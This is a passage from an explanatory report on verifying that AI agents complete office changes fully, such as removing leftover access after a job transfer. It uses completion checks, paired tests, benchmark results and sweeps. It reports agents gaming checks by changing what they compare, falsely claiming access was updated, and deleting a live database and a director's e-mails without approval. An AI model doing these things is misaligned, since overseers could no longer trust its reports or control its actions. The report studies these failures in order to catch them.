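| Reddy and colleagues, airline service, GPT-4o mini | Code inspects each change before it happens | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Reddy and colleagues, airline service, GPT-5.2 | Code inspects each change before it happens | 61.2% | 71.6% |
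| Zhang and colleagues, command-line tasks | Separate model reviews the finished work | About 55% | 62% to 65% |
| Zhang and colleagues, software repairs | Separate model reviews the finished work | 71% | 75% to 78% |
| Yang and colleagues, desktop tasks | Separate model reads the saved result | 23.1% | 26.9% |
| *Verified Tool Calls*, customer activation with frequent faults | Code tests the postcondition before any retry | 64% | 100% |

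The airline trial is the closest to office work. Its tools would carry out any correctly formed request, including a cancellation that company policy prohibited, so Reddy and colleagues added code to block such actions. The improvement for GPT-4o mini held up in 750 further runs, where success rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. But this code inspects only the changes an agent proposes, so catching a revocation that the agent never proposed requires a check at the end.

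The customer-activation trial tested postconditions on a simulated system that often timed out or showed out-of-date records. The agent had to create a customer, activate the account and send one welcome message. The check mainly prevented duplicate messages, so its perfect score is weak evidence that it would catch old records left in place. Each figure is also based on only 25 runs.

In the coding trial, the reviewer received the task, the agent's changes and, in some versions, the full trace. It could run its own tests but not edit the work. On the command-line tasks, the success rate was 62.7% with one review, 65.6% with two and 66.1% with four. Most of the benefit came from the first two rounds, which supports a repair limit of about two.

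Yang and colleagues found four extra successes in 108 tasks, which could be due to chance. Their reviewer rejected only 8 of the 76 imperfect results it saw, and six of the 28 tasks it sent back at least once ended in success. It was good at finding missing or unsaved files. But it had only the user's request to go by, so when it misread the request in the same way as the agent, it accepted the same wrong value. A written condition such as "no active role lets Dana approve payments" keeps the reviewer from repeating the agent's misreading, provided somebody else wrote the condition.

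Two other trials measured whether agents finished too early or made false reports. In runs that started with incomplete evidence, unsupported answers fell from 40 of 66 with a looser check to none with Liu's code. Supported answers rose slightly across all 132 runs, from 92 to 97, so the stricter check didn't achieve this by blocking good work. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) found that giving agents a way to verify postconditions cut incorrect final claims by 27.8 percentage points across three model families, although the benefit varied widely among them.

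Outside checks therefore have good support as a general method. To test whether they reduce missed removals, a trial would need to give agents many transfers like Dana's, with old roles in several systems, and compare the final records with and without the check.

### How a completion check fails

If a company's list of systems to check omits one, such as a travel-expenses tool, the check will miss any old role still recorded there. Somebody has to compare the list with the software the company actually uses.

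The check can also be wrong because some systems answer queries from a copy that lags behind the original. AP-31 may still look active a minute after the agent ended it, which causes a false alarm. The opposite error is worse, because a newly created role may not appear yet and the condition then passes when it should fail. The method in *Verified Tool Calls* returns "unknown" when the records are inconclusive, then waits and reads them again. The developer has to base the wait on the system's longest normal delay.

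An overnight synchronisation may also restore AP-31 after the check has passed. The company can safely repeat the check after the synchronisation has run, because the check changes nothing.

False alarms come from faulty conditions as well as from delays. When Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked action with the correct solution, their cancellation rule was right all 161 times, but their baggage rule was wrong in 40 of 42 cases. In *MultiVerse*, code wrongly rejected an estimated 2.1% of attempts before its developers corrected it. Such an error in a completion check can do more than waste time, because the agent will try to repair a record that was already right. Before using a condition, the company should test it on past transfers known to be correct.

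An agent may also pass the check without doing the work. *Finding the Right Fit* describes two runs in which the agent reduced the number of detected differences to zero, in one by repairing its work and in the other by changing what it compared. An agent could similarly satisfy "no active role lets Dana approve payments" by deleting Dana's account or reassigning AP-31 to her colleague Omar. The frame conditions catch both, because Dana must keep her e-mail and supplier-list access and nobody else's roles may change. The agent must also have no access to the conditions, the `before` copy or the checking code.

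Sebin and colleagues' example of a cleared alert has a similar weakness. An agent with permission to dismiss alerts can clear one without fixing the fault, so the check should also test the service itself.

### How many misses escape

Let N be the number of transfers, m the share in which the agent misses a removal, and d the share of those misses that the check detects. The number that escape is

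N × m × (1 − d).

Suppose a company makes 1,000 transfers a month and its agent misses a removal in 5% of them. That gives 50 misses.

| Detection rate | Misses detected | Misses that escape |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 50 |
| 10.5%, as for Yang and colleagues' reviewer | About 5 | About 45 |
| 90% | 45 | 5 |
| 99% | 49.5 | 0.5 |

The 10.5% figure comes from a different kind of task, so it shows only that an independent check can be weak. The other rates are invented.

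Even when a check has a high detection rate, many misses can escape if it can't read one of the systems. Suppose 10 of the 50 misses each month are in a system the check can't read, and it detects 99% of the other 40. Then 10.4 misses escape each month, compared with 0.5 if it could read every system and detected 99% of all 50. Connecting the missing system would prevent 9.9 of these escapes, while raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% in the other systems would prevent 0.4.

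As the agent improves, false alarms make up a larger share of all alarms. If the check detects 90% of missed removals and wrongly rejects 2.1% of correct transfers, it raises about 45 real alarms and 20 false ones a month. If a better agent misses only 0.5% of removals, the same check raises between four and five real alarms and still about 21 false ones, so more than four in five alarms are wrong. Staff may start to dismiss them, and the agent will spend most of its repairs on records that were already correct. The company therefore has to make the check's conditions more accurate as its agent improves.

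## Measuring missed removals before and after deployment

The 5% miss rate in the last example is invented, so a company has to measure its own agent's rate. It can run test transfers before deploying the agent, and afterwards search the live records for old entries the agent should have removed.

### Testing in pairs

If every test transfer contains something to remove, an agent can pass them all by removing everything. Each test transfer should therefore be paired with another in which a similar old record has to stay.

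Dana's role AP-31 works for both. In one version, the role lets her approve payments, so the agent must end it. In the other, it only lets her view invoices, which company policy allows purchasing staff to do, so the agent must leave it in place. The request, the role's name and all the other records are identical, so the agent has to open AP-31 to find out which version it has.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) used 263 pairs of tasks to test whether agents can tell when not to act. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail of the request, the records or the tools, which makes an action right in one task and wrong in the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right. An agent that acts at random with probability q gets a pair right with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 25%. The best of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right,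 and 13 scored below 50%. All 17 models predate the current generation.

Newer models do better than earlier ones when tool output reveals the problem. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) tested agents on cancelling a customer's flight reservation when two reservations matched the request. When the search displayed one reservation but gave a count of two, 36 earlier agents cancelled the displayed one in 54% of runs, while Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra never did so. When the search returned only the first match, with no sign of the second, those three models cancelled it in 93% to 100% of runs.

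No agent could have done better there without asking the user. Zhao and colleagues prove that if an agent can read exactly the same information in two situations, it is equally likely to act in both before it asks a question. A pair of test cases is therefore fair only if the agent can discover the difference between them. If the accounting tool showed only "AP-31, finance role" in both versions, a failure would be the tool's fault.

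The wording of the request also affects what agents do. One user asked for Maria Gonzalez's account to be deactivated and added that she had no projects, although the record showed one. On tasks like this, agents went ahead in 28% of runs when the user made a false statement like that, and in 67% when the user gave only the instruction. The statement seems to have given agents something to check. A test for transfers should include requests with and without such statements.

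An agent can also pass the twin by luck, because one that never opens the accounting package leaves AP-31 in place. It is better for the agent to look up the evidence and then decide not to act, which *From Evidence to Action* (2026) calls "investigated non-action". Giving credit only when the agent passes both versions removes most of the lucky passes, since an agent that never looks will fail the other version. The tester can also check the trace to see whether the agent read AP-31.

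### Scoring the outcomes separately

A single pass rate mixes missed removals with every other mistake. The tester should record whether the agent granted the new role and whether it ended the old one, which gives four outcomes for each version of the task.

| What the agent did | AP-31 had to end | AP-31 had to stay |
|---|---|---|
| Granted the new role, ended AP-31 | Correct | Deleted too much |
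| Granted the new role, kept AP-31 | Half-finished | Correct |
| Didn't grant the new role, ended AP-31 | Missing addition | Missing addition, and deleted too much |
| Didn't grant the new role, kept AP-31 | Nothing done | Missing addition |

The missed-removal rate can be a share of all runs or of only the runs in which the agent made every addition. Suppose two agents each leave 10 of 100 transfers half-finished. The first completes 80 and does nothing in 10, while the second completes 20 and does nothing in 70. Both have a rate of 10% over all runs. Among runs with every addition made, the first misses the removal in 10 of 90, or 11%, and the second in 10 of 30, or 33%. The second agent matches the first over all runs only because it so often does nothing, so a company should report both rates.

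### A test that starts from known records

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) describe a test that a company could copy. Their system, ThinkingBox, contains 507 office tasks at five fictional organisations, including a car insurer and a bank's internal support desk. They ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task.

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* explains one task in detail. A hotel guest wants a quiet room. At the start, the booking has no special requests and the guest's support ticket is open. At the end, the booking must contain the request and the ticket must be solved, so the task has an additive half and a subtractive half. Each run has four stages:

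1. A program starts a private copy of the company's systems and loads the starting records.
2. The agent talks to a simulated guest, who gives the booking number only when asked. It can change records only through the tools provided.
3. The program compares the final records with the expected ones.
4. The program shuts down the private copy, so nothing carries over to the next run.

This isolation is especially important for removals. If one run ended AP-31 and the next started from the records it left, the second agent would pass without doing anything because the role would already be gone.

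The test lets the agent make its calls in any order, and a model judge checks only wording, such as whether the agent told the guest that a quiet room wasn't guaranteed.

Each task has only one correct final state, so Li and colleagues left out cases with several defensible outcomes. On 477 of the tasks, a run passes if the records are right, regardless of what the agent told the user. A company that wants to know how often its agent reports missed removals as done also has to record the agent's closing messages.

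Li and colleagues also sorted the failed runs by their main visible fault. For GPT-5.4, that fault was a missing required change in 1.6% of failures and a wrong change in 8.3%. The averages across 14 models were 2.9% and 10.3%. The share for missing changes is not a rate of missed removals, because it includes missing additions and excludes any run with a tool error from which the agent didn't recover. Such errors account for 89.6% of GPT-5.4's failures.

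One of the runs with a tool error does involve a missed removal. Daniel, a newly promoted employee of the fictional bank, had read-only access to an administration panel and asked for permission to make changes. The agent should have revoked his old access, granted the new access and recorded the change in a ticket. It tried to grant the new access first and got an error, because the bank's software refused to add it while the old access was in force. The agent then told Daniel that it had updated his access, but he had only his old access instead of both the old and the new.

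In another run, a customer's food mixer was 15 days late, and the support ticket should have stayed on hold until the carrier resolved the problem. The agent opened a ticket but marked it solved. A test that required every ticket to be closed would have rewarded this mistake, so tests need to include some records that should stay open.

### One success and repeated success

Running each task 20 times allows three different measures of success.

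| Measure | Meaning | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | Average chance that a single run succeeds | 65.36% |
| pass@20 | Share of tasks on which at least one of 20 runs succeeds | 91.12% |
| pass^20 | Average chance that 20 runs of the same task all succeed | 30.62% |

If an agent succeeds in c of N runs of a task, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k) and pass^k = (c / N)^k,

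where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a. The published scores are averages over all 507 tasks. A task with 10 successes in 20 runs adds a full point to pass@20 and almost nothing to pass^20.

Microsoft reports a pass^20 of 25.25% for GPT-5.4 because it counts only the 128 tasks on which all 20 runs succeeded. The formula in the paper also gives partial credit when some runs fail, so a task with 19 successes contributes 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. Two agents' scores are comparable only if they come from the same formula.

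A high pass@20 is little reassurance when the agent changes live records, because each failed attempt may already have left Dana with two roles. The company needs the agent to succeed repeatedly. If it makes 20 similar transfers a week, pass^20 is the closest of the three measures to the chance of a week without a mistake.

The averages can also hide how predictable an agent is. GPT-6 Astra's pass@1 of 58.31% is lower than GPT-5.4's, but its pass^20 is 46.89%. It passed 231 tasks every time and failed 147 every time. GPT-5.4 passed 334 tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. A company could learn which transfers GPT-6 Astra can't handle and give them to a person, but GPT-5.4's failures would be harder to anticipate.

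### How partial credit hides the last step

In the completion check on Dana's transfer, 12 of the 13 conditions held while AP-31 was still active. If the conditions were weighted equally, that run would score 92% with partial credit but fail under strict scoring.

*ClawMark* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of score for seven models on 100 office tasks. Each task lasts several simulated working days and has about 15 checks on average.

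| Model | Weighted partial credit | Strict pass |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.8 | 14.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.6 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.0 | 9.0% |

Sonnet earns the most partial credit, but Opus finishes more tasks. ClawForge's scores for repairing wrong records show a similar gap. In ClawMark, the agents failed 31.6% of all checks, but 53.6% of the checks on whether they saved the required change in the right system. Those checks cover additions and edits as well as removals.

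Giving the important check more weight doesn't solve the problem. In one task, an agent running on Kimi K2.5 approved a car insurance claim a day before the technical report arrived, which the rules prohibited. The check for this had a high weight, yet failing it lowered the score only from 58.1% to 48.8%. An agent that misses a required removal should fail the task, whatever else it got right.

Strict scores fall as the number of checks grows. An agent that passes each of 15 independent checks 95% of the time passes all 15 only 46% of the time. This makes strict scores hard to compare between tests with different numbers of checks, so the tester should publish the missed-removal rate beside them.

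### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose that an agent completes every test transfer without missing a removal. Its true miss rate, p, may still be above zero. The chance of n independent trials without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that still has a 5% chance of producing such a result is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With 95% confidence, the true rate is therefore below about 3/n.

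| Independent trials without a miss | Miss rate is probably below | Misses this allows in 1,000 transfers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100 |
| 100 | 3% | 30 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

Three hundred trials with no missed removals support a claim that the miss rate is under 1%, but a company with 1,000 transfers a month could still have up to 10 misses. If the agent misses one removal in the 300, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. The developer may fix the fault and test again, but should use new transfers, because the agent's revised instructions reflect the original transfers.

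Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody observed in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that researchers also have to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for those effects. A tester who never queries the accounting package will record no misses there, even after 3,000 trials. The trials also have to resemble the company's real transfers, with old roles spread across as many systems and with as many awkward exceptions.

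### Why repeated runs are not independent trials

The rule applies only to independent trials, and runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. If a tester runs one transfer 300 times and the agent always finds AP-31, the later runs add almost no information about other transfers.

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a small coding agent, which solved 10 of 128 tasks in all eight runs and 83 in none.

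If a tester runs each task R times and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task, the variance of the average score is larger than it would be for independent runs by a factor of

1 + (R − 1)ρ.

Zhou and colleagues found a median ρ of 0.744. Dividing 300 runs by this factor gives a rough number of independent trials to use as n in the 3/n rule.

| How the tester gets 300 runs | Roughly equivalent independent trials | Upper limit after no misses |
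|---|---|---|
| 300 transfers, once each | 300 | 1% |
| 60 transfers, 5 times each | 75 | 4% |
| 15 transfers, 20 times each | 20 | 15% |

The correlation will differ for office work. The standard errors that Li and colleagues report imply a value of roughly 0.6 for GPT-5.4 and 0.85 for GPT-6 Astra, so the coding figure is a plausible guide but can't replace measurement. Two transfers that differ only in the employee's name are barely more independent than two runs of one transfer, and the same is true of the two halves of a pair.

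Some repetition is still useful because pass^k can't be measured without it. Zhou and colleagues recommend running each task two or three times in a pilot and spending the rest of the budget on more tasks. On their problems, even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) follows the same principle by treating each of its 15 tasks, rather than each of the five attempts per task, as the unit of analysis.

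### Searching live records for leftovers

Test transfers can't include every old role in a real company, and the check at the end of a run can't see a role that another program restores a week later. The company can look for these with a sweep, a scheduled program that searches the live records for broken rules. If each invoice may have only one active approver, this query finds the violations:

```sql
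SELECT   invoice_id, COUNT(*) AS active_approvers
FROM     invoice_approvers
WHERE    status = 'active'
GROUP BY invoice_id
HAVING   COUNT(*) > 1;
```

A second query could list everyone who can both raise orders and approve payments, using roles from all the company's systems. It would find Dana through AP-31 without using any record of her job change. It would also find leftover roles from transfers that people made by hand years before the company had an agent.

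A sweep shortens the time a leftover stays in place. In the earlier cost example, a missed removal costs $2 an hour and lasts until the next access review, for a total of $1,000. A nightly sweep would find it within one eight-hour working day, so the overlap would cost at most $16 if someone ended the role promptly.

However, a sweep can find only what a rule prohibits. If Dana kept access to a folder of old tax forms, she might not break any rule about combinations of roles. Her manager could catch this in an access review, which involves reading a list of everything she can use and deciding what she still needs. But reviews are slow, and a manager with 40 lists to approve may confirm them all without reading. Using both methods helps, because managers have less to review if the sweep has already removed the obvious cases.

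To estimate how many leftovers its sweep misses, the company can also plant some in test accounts and count how many the sweep finds. If the sweep finds 16 of 20, its detection rate is about 80%. Finding 40 real leftovers would then suggest that about 50 exist, though with only 20 planted cases, the real total could be from the low 40s to almost 70. The estimate holds only if the planted leftovers are as hard to find as the real ones. To find leftovers that break no written rule, a person can check a random sample of completed transfers in full, and the 3/n rule applies to that sample too.

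### Controllers that restore a declared state

Some software goes further and corrects the records itself. In Kubernetes, a system for running programs on many machines, an engineer declares the state that should exist, such as three copies of a web server. A program called a controller continuously compares that declaration with what is running. If it finds two copies, it starts another, and if it finds four, it stops one. The engineer doesn't have to request the removal because the declaration already implies it.

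A company could manage access in the same way by declaring that Dana holds the purchasing role and can read the supplier list. The controller would end every other role it manages for her, including AP-31. This prevents many missed removals, but only if the agent replaces Dana's whole list of declared access. If the agent adds the purchasing role and leaves the approver role in the declaration, the controller will keep the approver role active and restore it a few minutes after an administrator revokes it by hand.

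A declaration also covers only the objects that the controller manages, so Kubernetes can leave old objects behind. When an engineer deletes an object's description from the configuration files and reapplies the files, the object normally keeps running unless the engineer has turned on an option called pruning.

| Method | Who decides what is wrong | What happens next | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
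| Scheduled sweep | The author of the rule | Someone receives a report | Leftovers that break no rule |
| Access review | The employee's manager | The manager asks for removals | Slow, and managers may approve without reading |
| Declared-state controller | The author of the declaration | The controller corrects the records | Enforces mistakes in the declaration |

### Overlaps that somebody wants

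A company may need two active approvers for a week, for example while Dana finishes approving the month's payments or Priya learns the job beside her. Expand-and-contract database changes also depend on a deliberate overlap. A sweep that deleted every extra record would break these arrangements, possibly at night when nobody was there to notice.

Reported accidents with agents show how much damage unapproved deletions can do. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reviews nine incidents. In one, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to make changes. In another, an agent called OpenClaw deleted the e-mails of a safety director at Meta. She believed it had lost her instruction to wait for approval when it summarised its conversation history. A sweep with permission to delete could do the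 same kind of damage on a schedule, though neither of these agents was running a sweep.

The company should keep a list of permitted overlaps. Each entry needs the record's number, a reason, an owner and an end date. The sweep skips the record until that date and reports it afterwards, so a temporary exception can't become permanent unnoticed. Only the process owner should be able to grant exceptions, as with the coordinator's list.

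A new sweep should only report what it finds. Once the process owner has confirmed that a rule rarely raises false alarms, the company can let the sweep suspend roles, because a suspension is easy to reverse. The sweep should reread each record just before suspending it, in case somebody has approved an exception since the search began. It also needs a limit on the number of changes per night. If a sweep that normally finds five leftovers finds 400, the most likely cause is a faulty query, and the sweep should stop and alert a person.

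### Repairing an old half-finished change

When a sweep finds a leftover record, the company can finish the change or undo it. During a run, a saga can do either, based on its log. A month later, the log may no longer match the records, because people have worked with both the old and new ones since then.

Suppose that the sweep finds AP-31 three weeks after Dana's transfer. The repair could go as follows:

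1. Check the list of permitted overlaps and ask the process owner whether anyone still needs AP-31.
2. Suspend the role while the investigation continues.
3. Find out what Dana, Lee and Priya have done since the transfer.
4. Decide whether to finish the change or undo it, and write new postconditions for the result.
5. Make the repair and run the completion check against those conditions.
6. Review every payment that Dana approved through AP-31 after she received the purchasing role.

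The third step determines the fourth.

| What has happened since | Repair |
|---|---|
| Dana has been raising orders for three weeks | Finish the change by ending AP-31 |
| The company cancelled the move on the first day, and nobody has used the new arrangement | Undo the change by ending the purchasing role and returning the invoices |
| The company cancelled the move, but Lee has already paid 7 of the 12 invoices | End the purchasing role and return only the 5 unpaid invoices |
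| Dana has moved again, to a third department | Do neither, and work out what her present job requires |

Once people have started to rely on the new record, finishing the change is usually safer than undoing it. Undoing it would take away Dana's current job and give her invoices that Lee has already dealt with. But an automatic rule such as "keep the newest record" would sometimes keep the wrong one. If Priya is the permanent approver and a colleague is covering for her this week, the rule would keep the colleague's temporary assignment.

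If the payment review shows that Dana approved a payment for an order she had raised herself, somebody independent has to check the order, the delivery and the supplier.

The company should then find out why the agent missed the role. If the search of existing records left out the accounting package, other transfers probably have the same fault, and the company should query for all of them at once instead of waiting for each to break a rule. The developer can turn the case into a new pair of test transfers, one in which the role must end and one in which it must stay.
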